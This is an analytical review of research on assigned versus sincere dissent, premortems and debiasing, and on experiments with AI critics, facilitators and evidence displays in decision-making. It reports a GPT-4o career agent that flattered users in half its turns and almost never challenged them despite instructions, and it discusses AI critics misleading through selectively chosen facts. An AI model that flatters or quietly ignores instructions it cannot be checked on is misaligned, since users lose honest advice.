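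Nobody has established whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy is better. In the 1986 experiment, dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found the reverse among 25 groups, although the groups with a devil's advocate took longer to finish their plans.

These experiments are good evidence that a critic improves the quality of a written plan, but their design limits what else they can show. The groups worked on business cases, and scorers judged the quality of their recommendations, which no company tried out. The comparison groups may also have been at a disadvantage. People told to reach consensus have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves, and people who read an expert's plan with a critique have more information than people who read only the plan. Some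 of the benefit credited to opposition may therefore have come from extra facts or from less pressure to agree. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly concluded that their chatbot seemed to moderate people's choices mainly by informing them.

Disagreement also looks less helpful in real teams than in the laboratory. De Dreu and Weingart pooled studies of teams and found that teams reporting more conflict over their tasks tended to perform worse. Failing teams have more to argue about, so the correlation doesn't show that arguing caused the poor performance. It does suggest that dissent is more useful when someone organises it and it ends when the decision is made.

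### Sincere and assigned dissent

People assigned to argue against a group's view may not believe their own case, and their colleagues know this. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long studied whether this matters. Her account in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which groups heard the same arguments from either a sincere dissenter or an assigned devil's advocate. The devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for their original position, while the sincere dissenter led them to think more broadly.

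That experiment left the advocate's real opinion unknown. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that the first advocate privately agreed with the position she was defending and that the second privately disagreed with it, but did not know what the third thought. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced, and results were better with the sincere dissenter than with any of the advocates.

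Part of the explanation could be that a sincere objection is itself evidence, whereas an assigned critic would have objected whatever she found. But the first kind of advocate did less good than the sincere dissenter even though she really held the dissenting view and the group knew it, which made her opinion just as informative. Something about the role itself therefore seems to weaken an objection. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. They may put less effort into answering an advocate because nothing they say is likely to change her position.

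A German research group independently found the same advantage for real disagreement. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups, all three had privately favoured the same option beforehand, while in others, one had favoured a different option. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to keep groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preference. Confidence helped explain the result, which makes sense because people who feel sure of their answer have little reason to look for objections.

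A more balanced search may not lead to a better decision, so the group's later experiment is more informative. It used a hidden profile, a problem that a group can solve only by combining facts that different members hold. Suppose three directors are comparing companies A and B. All three know the same three strengths of A. B has six strengths, but each director knows a different two. Each director therefore knows more strengths of A than of B and prefers A. If they shared what they knew, they would see that B has six strengths to A's three.

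Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, gave 135 three-person groups a hidden-profile problem in which they had to choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed succeeded significantly more often, even when every member's first choice was wrong. A dissenter can therefore help without knowing the answer, because disagreement gets people to share facts they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Stasser and Titus found no such benefit in a 1985 hidden-profile experiment, so the effect may depend on how researchers create the disagreement and distribute the facts among members.

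An organisation that wants sincere dissent can look for someone who already has doubts and ask her to speak, since appointing a person to dissent does not make her sincere. It can also tell readers whether the dissent they are reading is sincere or assigned. One of the CIA assessments that Artner and colleagues reviewed used a Team A/Team B exercise to present two rival forecasts of a country's politics, but did not indicate whether analysts really disagreed or were only following the technique. Artner and colleagues thought it should have, and that readers would also have wanted to know which groups of analysts favoured which forecast.

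### Premortems

The premortem owes much of its reputation to a claim by Gary Klein, the psychologist who developed it, that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Klein, whom Collins quotes in *The premortem*, cited experiments by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). Those experiments examined how many reasons people gave for an event and what kind, but did not test whether the reasons were correct. They support the idea that people explain an event more fully when they treat it as certain, but not Klein's claim that they identify reasons more correctly.

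According to Collins's account of Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), 178 university students each used one of five procedures to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Students who did a premortem, in which they imagined that the plan had already failed, lost about twice as much confidence as those who listed its pros and cons or only its cons. When the students went on to suggest solutions, the premortem group regained the most confidence.

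Since nobody carried out the plan, the experiment could not show how much confidence the plan deserved. Suppose a premortem lowers the manager's confidence in her acquisition from 70% to 55%. If about half of such deals pay off, her judgment has improved, but if three quarters do, it has worsened. The recovery is just as hard to interpret, because the students may have found solutions that made the plan safer or reassured themselves with ones that would not have worked. The main argument for the premortem is therefore that it reveals problems a team can check one by one.

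### Correcting one bias and creating its opposite

A procedure that always pushes people in the same direction will help some of them and harm others. Welton Chang and Philip Tetlock raised this problem in *Rethinking the Training of Intelligence Analysts* (2016), arguing that training warns analysts about overconfidence but hardly mentions underconfidence. An analyst who follows this warning may just become less confident in every estimate.

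Suppose two analysts respond to such a warning by moving their estimates 15 points closer to 50%. The first had been saying 90% about events that happen 75% of the time, so her estimates are now exactly right. The second had been saying 70% about events that happen 85% of the time. He now says 55%, which doubles his error from 15 points to 30. Their manager might see that both forecasts are more modest and consider the training a success.

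The evidence does not support giving everyone the same warning about confidence. Mandel and Barnes found that intelligence analysts' forecasts were too cautious, but *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found widespread overconfidence. Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance. The findings are compatible because they concern different people doing different tasks. An organisation should find out whether its own people are overconfident or too cautious before it tries to correct them.

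People can also be too open-minded. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments in which Tetlock found that developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Vivid stories about how each outcome might happen can make every outcome seem more likely, so that the probabilities people assign add up to well over 100%. Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson replied that intelligence services use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several possible futures rather than to predict which one will happen. That is a reasonable defence, but a policymaker who has to act still needs to know how likely each scenario is.

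Even the most encouraging field test doesn't rule out this worry. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, gave graduate students one training session against confirmation bias, either before or after they solved a business case modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Students trained beforehand were less likely to choose the inferior option, which fitted the hypothesis the case suggested. Nobody had told them that the case was related to the training, so they must have applied the lesson without a reminder. But because the suggested hypothesis was wrong, training that simply made students suspicious of any obvious answer would have produced the same result. A second case in which the obvious answer was right would have shown whether this had happened.

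### How firm is the pattern?

General reviews of structured techniques disagree about devil's advocacy. Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, assessed 12 techniques using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for three: devil's advocacy, brainstorming and analysis of competing hypotheses. He also concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis, and that weighing evidence seems to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis. Artner and colleagues were more doubtful, citing studies in which a devil's advocate did not make people genuinely re-examine their assumptions and sometimes increased their confidence in the answer they already preferred.

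Coulthart's verdict deserves some caution because most of the trials in which ACH failed to help came out after his review. His own experiment, with 21 students, supported his conclusion about weighing evidence but not the one about conflict. Still, the two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because a critic can both improve a group's written plan and provoke its members into defending the option they already prefer, and researchers will see whichever effect they measure.

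| Study | Where the opposition came from | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Lord and colleagues | The participant's own reasoning | Bias in judging studies and choosing questions |
| Koriat and colleagues | The participant's own reasoning | Match between confidence and correct answers |
| Schweiger and Sandberg | An assigned critic or a rival plan | Quality of recommendations and assumptions |
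| Nemeth and colleagues | A sincere or assigned dissenter | Number and quality of solutions |
| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) | Real disagreement or an assigned critic | Balance of the information sought |
| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) | Real disagreement | Whether the group found the right answer |
| Veinott and colleagues | An imagined failure | Confidence in a plan |

The more successful methods tend to direct people to something specific, such as a reason their answer could be wrong or a fact that only one colleague knows. They also tend to work better when the dissenter sincerely disagrees. Several kinds of experiment support the value of specificity, though many of them are small and decades old. The evidence for sincerity comes from fewer research groups, and the three experiments that compared sincere with assigned dissent did not score decisions against a known right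 answer. None of the experiments in the table varied both specificity and sincerity, so they don't show whether a sincere colleague with vague doubts would help more than an assigned critic with a damaging fact.

Critics clearly do not have to be sincere to help, because those in the experiments Schwenk pooled were assigned, and people still made better judgments with them than without them. The manager's best choice is probably a director who already doubts the deal. If everyone on the board likes it, an assigned critic is still worth having, as long as the board asks her for facts it can check, such as why the large customers left, and gives no weight to her opposition itself. The same advice would apply to an AI told to object.

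## What happens when an AI argues against the favoured option?

An AI that argues against people's views can change their minds. In one large experiment, groups with an AI critic made better decisions, but the AI also helped them in other ways. Most other experiments either had no right answer to score decisions against or tested only beliefs that the researchers considered false. The best-supported finding is that an AI's objections persuade people mainly through specific facts and reasons.

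Researchers were testing language models as critics by 2024. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI that recommended an answer, one that analysed the options and one that played devil's advocate, at two levels of AI performance. Recommending was not always the most effective role, and analysing the options could be preferable when the AI performed poorly. Chun-Wei Chiang, Ming Yin and two co-authors (2024) studied a devil's advocate for groups that make decisions with an AI's help. Chiang and Yin later worked on the strongest test so far.

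### A facilitator that did not know the answer

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose among three candidates for a university post. It was a hidden-profile task, like the one Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used. Each candidate had ten ratings, and the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. For each candidate, every member saw the same four ratings and two that nobody else saw. A different candidate led on each member's sheet, with three exceptional ratings. The group had to combine their sheets to discover that candidate A had four exceptional ratings and the others had three each.

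A third of the groups discussed the candidates in a text chat without help. Another third shared an AI facilitator that posted to everyone, and in the remaining groups each member had a private facilitator. The facilitator could summarise the discussion, nudge quiet members or play devil's advocate. It saw only the candidates' ratings that people mentioned in the chat, so it had no information of its own about who was best.

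The software checked the chat every ten seconds. When it found a new message, GPT-5 scored each of the three interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be at that moment. The score for dissent rose if members agreed quickly without exploring alternatives or raising objections, and fell if they were already disagreeing, if nobody had made a concrete proposal, or if the AI had objected within the last few messages. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message for that intervention. For dissent, its instructions were to name the group's current favourite, pick a rival and give strong reasons for it in under 75 words, without inventing ratings.

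Without help, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) unanimously chose the right candidate. With the shared facilitator, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), and the same number did with private facilitators. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009 with the two kinds of facilitator combined), but the data are compatible with anything from a small improvement to a very large one.

Nobody knows how much of this improvement came from dissent, because every facilitator offered all three kinds of help. Nearly all participants with a facilitator received a summary. Only 56% of those with a private facilitator and 76% of those with a shared one received a devil's advocate message, yet the two kinds of group did equally well. The summary template also counted each candidate's exceptional ratings so far, and the right answer was by definition the candidate with the most. A group could therefore have identified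 the right candidate from a complete summary without hearing any objections.

The scoring rule also complicates the result. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for candidate A, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously for one of the candidates. Some of the gain may therefore have come from persuading the last member who disagreed. The package included a devil's advocate, yet it led to about 60% more messages of agreement, perhaps because people agree more readily once they have dealt with an objection.

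Members of these groups also started out favouring different candidates, which makes the task easier than if they all shared the same wrong favourite. The facilitator challenged a consensus that had formed within minutes, whereas the manager's board might have liked her deal for months. Alsobay and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, ran a larger hidden-profile experiment, with 1,475 people in 281 groups choosing a city for a sporting event. A GPT-4o facilitator got groups to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved their decisions. Córdova and colleagues attribute their better result to their facilitator's design, but the different model and task could also explain it.

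Córdova and colleagues found no difference in mental workload between groups with and without a facilitator. Participants preferred the shared facilitator to the private one on seven of eight survey questions, and some disliked the idea that their colleagues were receiving different messages.

### Groups with unequal power

Dissent is harder when the person who disagrees depends on the others. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 48 Koreans in groups of four. Three "seniors" read instructions that favoured a safe choice, such as promoting the employee with a proven record. One "junior" read instructions that favoured a bold choice, and believed the seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus. Each group made one decision alone and another with GPT-4o, which posted a counterargument after about every eight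 messages.

Satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale when the AI took part, and the juniors' satisfaction rose from 4.08 to 4.96. Reported workload rose slightly, from 3.93 to 4.12, but this increase could easily be due to chance. Juniors did not feel significantly safer about speaking up.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to 96 people in 24 groups. Half the groups had the same AI critic. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI a private message, which the AI reworded and posted as its own opinion. Only the junior knew about this channel, so the seniors could not tell that any of the objections came from a person.

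The channel was meant to protect juniors, but those who had it felt less safe disagreeing. Their average safety score was 3.17, compared with 4.08 for juniors whose groups had only the AI critic and 4.25 for those in groups with no AI. They were also less satisfied with the decision and reported more mental effort and time pressure than they did without the AI. One had to read the task, form an opinion and work out what to tell the AI all at once, and another complained about waiting eight turns for it to speak. Juniors also watched seniors dismiss their ideas when the AI presented them, and one senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

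These two papers should probably count as one experiment with an extension. The average and spread of the juniors' safety scores with the AI critic are identical in both, so the later paper seems to include the earlier groups. That leaves about a dozen juniors in each AI condition. The tasks had no right answer, and group decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. The AI critic may have made juniors happier with the decisions without changing them much.

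The private channel's failure still suggests a risk in relaying doubts anonymously. The AI posted a junior's sincere doubt as its own, so the seniors had no reason to treat it as more than a programmed objection. If the manager's assistant has doubts about her acquisition, an AI that passes them on anonymously could make them easier to ignore.

### A chatbot that challenges one person

People who consult a chatbot alone can switch to a more agreeable one. Braden Hall and William Hart tested how people react when a chatbot challenges them. Their experiment was published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, and Jason Lee (2026) describes it in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). Each of the 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. The first validated their thinking, the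 second challenged it, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions.

People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts in more depth. The ordinary model had much the same effects as the validating one.

Hall and Hart interpret the longer, deeper replies as a sign of greater mental effort. That is reasonable, but people also write more when defending themselves, and they can feel they have learned something when they haven't. The experiment did not test whether anyone handled the relationship better afterwards. But it shows why a company might hesitate to make a challenging chatbot its default, since people may need to use it for some time before they see any benefit.

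How an AI disagrees with people may affect how they respond. The newsletter article *Designed to Agree* describes two experiments in which 1,035 Americans discussed their firmest political positions with a chatbot that disagreed with them. One version was blunt, one hedged and acknowledged the user's view, and one also asked questions and paraphrased what the user said. People who talked to the third version ended up with more intellectual humility and less extreme views, though not necessarily more accurate ones.

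An AI advisor instructed to disagree gently may not disagree at all. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Harari (2026) examined 17,930 turns of conversation from a trial of a GPT-4o agent that helped people reflect on their careers. The agent was instructed not to flatter people and to challenge them gently. It praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them, though it obeyed rules that were easy to check, such as a limit on reply length.

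Participants still ended up more doubtful about their career plans than people who answered the same questions in a written survey. Harari links this to pressure to decide. The survey asked for each decision once, but the agent asked again when people hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended up the most doubtful. Hesitant people may have ended up doubtful anyway. Even so, an AI can apparently unsettle people without giving them any reason to change their minds.

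### Facts and conspiracy theories

The most detailed evidence on what makes an AI's objections persuasive comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. In the first experiment, with 1,290 people, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which mattered.

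| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard, with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be brief (about half as many words) | 13.8 |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version of the AI without facts differed clearly from the standard one. It used stories, analogies and emotional appeals instead, and averaged fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Across conversations, belief also fell further when the AI relied more on evidence and sources, but building rapport made no detectable difference.

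In a second experiment with 903 people, a control group talked to the AI about something else, such as cats and dogs. Their belief in their theory fell by 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 for people who discussed their theory with the AI. A single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the full conversation's effect, so most of the benefit did not require a back-and-forth debate.

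The effect may not come from facts alone. The instruction to avoid evidence also removed logical argument, citations and alternative explanations, so the experiment cannot show which of these matters most. The groups were also too small to detect modest differences, so a feature that accounted for a third of the effect could easily have looked irrelevant.

This experiment is compatible with the finding that a chatbot that listens works better than a blunt one, because Costello and colleagues told some participants they were in a debate but did not make the AI any ruder. Political positions also depend partly on values, which facts alone may not settle.

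Despite the average change, 45% of participants in the evidence-based versions who explained their reaction (474 of 1,058) were no less sure of their theory afterwards. A University of Maryland thesis, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, found even less change, with most people keeping their original views after ChatGPT's rebuttals. The thesis also reports that the model drifted from its instructions and made unsupported claims, so its participants may not have received equally good evidence.

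The main difficulty for the manager is that these experiments treated the user's belief as false from the start, so arguing against it was always right and any drop in belief counted as success. An AI that argued just as skilfully against true beliefs might have lowered those too. Costello and colleagues cite research in which factual claims also made AI more persuasive about elections and British political issues, where voters disagree about which side is right.

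Suppose ten independent facts bear on the manager's deal. Seven favour it, each 1.5 times as likely to be true if the deal is good as if it is bad, and three count against it just as strongly. If she starts out 70% sure the deal is good, she should be about 92% sure after hearing all ten. An AI told to argue against her could say only true things and still mislead her by mentioning just the three unfavourable facts. If she took them for a fair sample, her confidence would fall to about 41% and she would turn down a good deal.

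### Do people discount an AI told to disagree?

A manager who knows that an AI will always object should ignore its verdict and weigh only its facts, remembering that it left out those that favour the option. The experiments suggest that people weigh the facts but may not allow for the missing ones.

In the conspiracy experiment, warning people that the AI would try to change their minds reduced its effect from 10.9 points to 9.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At least half the effect very probably survived the warning. People who distrusted AI changed their minds less than people who trusted it, but still considerably. This makes sense if they were responding to checkable facts. For example, the rod that held out the flag on the Moon explains why the flag did not hang limp just as well when the source wants to persuade. Less reassuringly, people barely allowed for the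 AI having chosen which facts to present. This did them little harm because the theories were mostly false, but it could do the manager a good deal of harm.

The seniors in the Korean groups found an AI's objections much easier to dismiss. Their AI mostly asked questions designed to provoke thought, and it had no information that the group lacked. A question like "Have you considered the other candidate?" is easier to dismiss than a specific fact about that candidate. The seniors also had power, a majority and instructions to prefer the safe option. Any of these could explain their reaction, as could their talking to one another without needing to answer the AI.

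None of these studies told some people that the AI would object regardless of the evidence and others that it would object only for good reason. There is therefore no proper AI equivalent of the comparison Nemeth and colleagues made between sincere and assigned dissent in people. That comparison would be harder to set up with AI, because it is not obvious what would make a model's dissent sincere. The closest equivalent to sincere dissent is probably an assessment the model made before anyone told it which side to take.

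### When should an AI object?

The AI critic in the Korean groups objected on a schedule, about every eight messages, and the facilitator in the hiring task objected when people agreed too quickly. None of these experiments tested an AI that objects only when the evidence counts against the favoured option.

Objecting on a schedule is simple, but the objections come whether or not anyone needs them. In a group whose members hold different facts, it makes more sense for the AI to object only when they agree quickly, because early agreement suggests that they have not shared those facts. The AI can apply this rule without knowing the answer, but it cannot tell whether a group has agreed too soon or the choice is easy. The rule also makes little sense for a person who asks for advice alone. The manager already favours the deal, so an AI that objects whenever everyone present agrees would object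 every time.

An AI's objection is more informative when it is based on evidence. Suppose 400 managers each favour a deal and are 70% sure of it, and 280 of the deals are good and 120 are bad. An AI that always objects will be wrong 280 times. If it objects only when its own assessment is negative, and its assessments are right 75% of the time, it will object to 90 of the bad deals and 70 of the good ones, so more than half of its 160 objections will be correct. This AI is an independent advisor that stays silent when it agrees, so its silence should raise a manager's confidence as much as a yes would.

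This rule can fail because it relies on the model's judgment, and a sycophantic model may raise no objections. The career agent that almost never challenged anyone would have seemed to have no concerns, and a manager who took its silence as support would become overconfident. A developer can reduce this danger by having one copy of the model assess the deal without being told what the manager wants, and having another copy write the objection if the assessment is negative. Córdova and colleagues similarly separated the decision to intervene from the writing of the message, although the model that made the decision could see which candidate the group favoured.

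Sometimes an AI cannot assess the evidence because the manager has told it too little. If it has only her enthusiastic description of the competitor, it would have to guess to build a case against the deal. It would do better to ask why the large customers left, which is worth knowing whether or not she wants to buy the company.

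## What happens when an AI sets out the evidence for every option?

An AI that sets out the evidence for every option can make people less likely to follow it when it is wrong, but this seldom makes their decisions more accurate overall. Of the four experiments closest to this design, only one found better judgments, and it had no comparison group working without AI. This format can also mislead people by making a weak case look as strong as a good one.

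### Evaluative AI

In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always announces the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what her friend is thinking of doing and gives evidence for and against it. She does the same for any alternative the friend raises, but never recommends one. Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, and only three chose Bluster. Yet most decision-support software works like Bluster, recommending an answer and then explaining it.

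Miller calls software that works like Prudence "evaluative AI". In one example, a doctor has to choose among seven possible diagnoses for a skin lesion. The software highlights the three most plausible, and the doctor picks one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma, a form of skin cancer. The lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor then decides on a diagnosis. Miller intends evaluative AI for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to think about, such as the manager's acquisition.

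The idea is closely related to ACH, which also keeps rival hypotheses in view and includes the evidence against each one. But an ACH user checks each item of evidence against all the hypotheses, whereas Miller's user examines one hypothesis at a time. If the manager asks only whether the founders want to retire, she will see the lost customers listed as evidence against that hypothesis, but she may not learn how much better they fit a declining business. Her prior beliefs still determine which hypotheses she examines, even though they don't affect the evidence she sees for each one.

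Starting with a favourite option may not be a serious problem if the decision maker also sees the evidence against it. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

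### Weight of evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the proposal into working software. For each item of evidence, the software calculates a weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

weight = log (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability if it is false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the software can add up the weights of independent items.

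Suppose the manager has two items of evidence about whether the competitor's business is declining. Losing customers is ten times as likely if the business is declining as it is if the founders simply want to retire, so its weight for decline is log₁₀ 10, or 1.0. Keeping every senior employee is 1.25 times as likely if the founders simply want to retire, so its weight for decline is −0.1. The total is 0.9, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 8. If she initially thought a decline was 30% likely, her odds rise from 3:7 to 24:7, a probability of about 77%.

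With three or more hypotheses, "false" covers several alternatives, so the weight of a piece of evidence also depends on how likely those alternatives are relative to one another.

### Two early tests that disagree

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of each house, such as its age and location, and one of three displays based on a model's calculations. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

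They scored participants' confidence with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability a participant assigns to an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer and the evidence about it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.290 |
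| The same evidence, but not the answer | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.295 |
| The evidence about all three prices, but not the answer | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.267 |

People who saw the evidence about every price were much less likely to agree with the model when it was wrong (over-reliance), but somewhat more likely to disagree with it when it was right (under-reliance). Their Brier scores were significantly better than those of the other two groups, and they took no longer. But someone who ignored the display and reported 50% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.25, which is better than the average in any group.

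The benefit also depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with the first group, people who saw all the evidence agreed with the model less often, by 20.6 percentage points when it was wrong and 6.6 when it was right. Even if everyone who stopped agreeing with a wrong answer had found the right one, the gains and losses would cancel out when the model was right about 76% of the time. With a more accurate model, people would make better decisions if they saw its recommendation instead, if the display changed agreement by the same amounts.

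In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence about every price relied on it more often than the others, and some noticed when two prices had about equally strong support. But they also followed the model's evidence when it was misleading. For one house, every item of evidence favoured a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone who saw this evidence chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

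*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such improvement. In this experiment, 375 people in Germany used 20 characteristics, such as age and education, to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. They could earn up to £6 for accurate estimates. A control group worked alone, and the other groups had help from a simple statistical model.

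| Help from the model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
| Evidence only, shown immediately | 0.185 |
| None | 0.200 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence only, behind buttons | 0.230 |

The last group represented evaluative AI and had the worst average score, but the differences among the five groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.154). People in that group also took about ten seconds longer per estimate than those working alone.

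Kornowicz concludes that participants engaged with the evidence only superficially. But 57 of the 91 people who had to click for the evidence opened it in every round, usually viewing both sides within a few seconds. That is close to the share in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), where about two thirds of participants opened every document that bore on an AI's claims. In that study, people relied less on the AI when they used the evidence, though more sceptical people may also have been more inclined to look. The number of clicks therefore doesn't explain Kornowicz's result. A better explanation may be that participants let the display replace some of their own thinking. When explaining their estimates, those who had to click for the evidence mentioned about half as many of the individuals' characteristics as people working alone (1.6 compared with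 3.1).

The two experiments also differed in how they presented the evidence. Le and colleagues showed it by default as bar charts. Kornowicz put it behind buttons and added written descriptions because people in a pretest had struggled with charts. In Kornowicz's experiment, people who saw the evidence immediately did better than those who had to click, so the default may matter, though the difference could be due to chance.

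The models' accuracy may matter more. Kornowicz's model was right about 15 of the 20 individuals in the sample, or 75%. The gains and losses in the house-price experiment would cancel out at almost exactly that accuracy, so a display that affected people in the same way would have made little difference to how accurate people were.

### Accuracy and the threshold for saying yes

Two people can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose two analysts each examine 100 real matches and 100 false ones. The first misses 30 real matches and accepts 10 false ones, while the second misses 10 and accepts 30. Both are right 80% of the time, but the second accuses three times as many innocent people.

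In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested whether an AI's recommendation changes how much evidence people need before they say yes. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, and others had help prepared with GPT-4 that was right 70% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to accept a theme than people working alone. Adding an explanation to the recommendation produced the largest shift. Letting people explore other interpretations alongside the recommendation did not remove the effect. Only those who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much of it as people with no AI. They also took longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for people who saw just a recommendation.

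Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but it is not clear that it did any harm. People working alone tended to reject themes unless the evidence was strong, so a lower threshold brought them closer to treating yes and no alike. Showing evidence without a recommendation leaves a person's threshold unchanged, whether or not it is a good one. If the manager accepts deals too readily, this kind of display won't correct her.

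Arguing for just one answer does not seem to be better. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate, even though the AI was usually right.

### Reading arguments for both answers

In the experiments by Le and colleagues and Kornowicz, the evidence came from simple statistical models. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with arguments written by a language model. In the first study, 192 people each answered four difficult questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first guessed on their own and were right 55% of the time. Half then read an argument for each answer, and everyone questioned a chatbot before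 making a final choice. The researchers used 2023 versions of OpenAI's models, which answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who had only the chatbot, but the difference was not statistically significant. On questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate (p < 0.001). That comparison was unplanned, so it needs repeating.

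These results are compatible because the model was wrong on only one question in four. If the arguments made no difference on the questions it got right, a 16-point gain on the ones it got wrong would raise overall accuracy by just four points, which a study of this size could easily miss. Neither group beat the model's own 75% accuracy, so people who always copied its first answer would have done at least as well.

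People who read both sides also moved less towards the model's answer, and their final Brier scores were worse (0.376 compared with 0.329). Recchia and colleagues attribute this to lower confidence in a model that was usually right. Suppose two people choose the same answers and are right 75% of the time. One is always 80% sure, and the other, having read a fluent argument for the opposite answer each time, is only 60% sure. By the formula Le and colleagues used, the first scores 0.19 and the second 0.21, so the more doubtful person is less well calibrated.

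### Building on the user's own reasons

An AI can also comment on the user's plan instead of making its own recommendation. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with ordinary recommendations in a study of 21 people. Each person managed a simulated portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old investor, choosing from 31 funds. One assistant recommended funds. The other asked participants to write down what they intended to buy or sell and why, then inserted its feedback into their text.

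The feedback fitted better into people's own thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, though with so few participants that difference is only suggestive. Recommendations took less effort to use and gave people more new ideas. Participants split evenly over which assistant they preferred. The trade-off makes sense. An AI that starts from the manager's reasons for buying the competitor can point out that she has not explained the lost customers, but it is less likely to suggest that her company build its own product instead. Its advice also depends on her prior by design, since a manager who opposed the deal would have written different reasons and received comments on those.

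### When a model carries out the technique itself

Developers could also have the model work through ACH or another technique before it answers, so that the user does not have to. Zhong and colleagues offered such techniques to 15 models, and whether they helped seems to have depended on the type of problem. With the techniques, 11 of the models produced better hypotheses on financial analysis, computer failures and accident investigations, but 12 produced worse ones on biomedical science, machine learning and social science.

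This pattern is plausible because the techniques come from intelligence work, which is more like investigating an accident than planning an experiment. The investigations also allowed any number of hypotheses, while the scientific problems called for only one. The manager's question about why the founders are selling is more like an investigation, so a technique may help.

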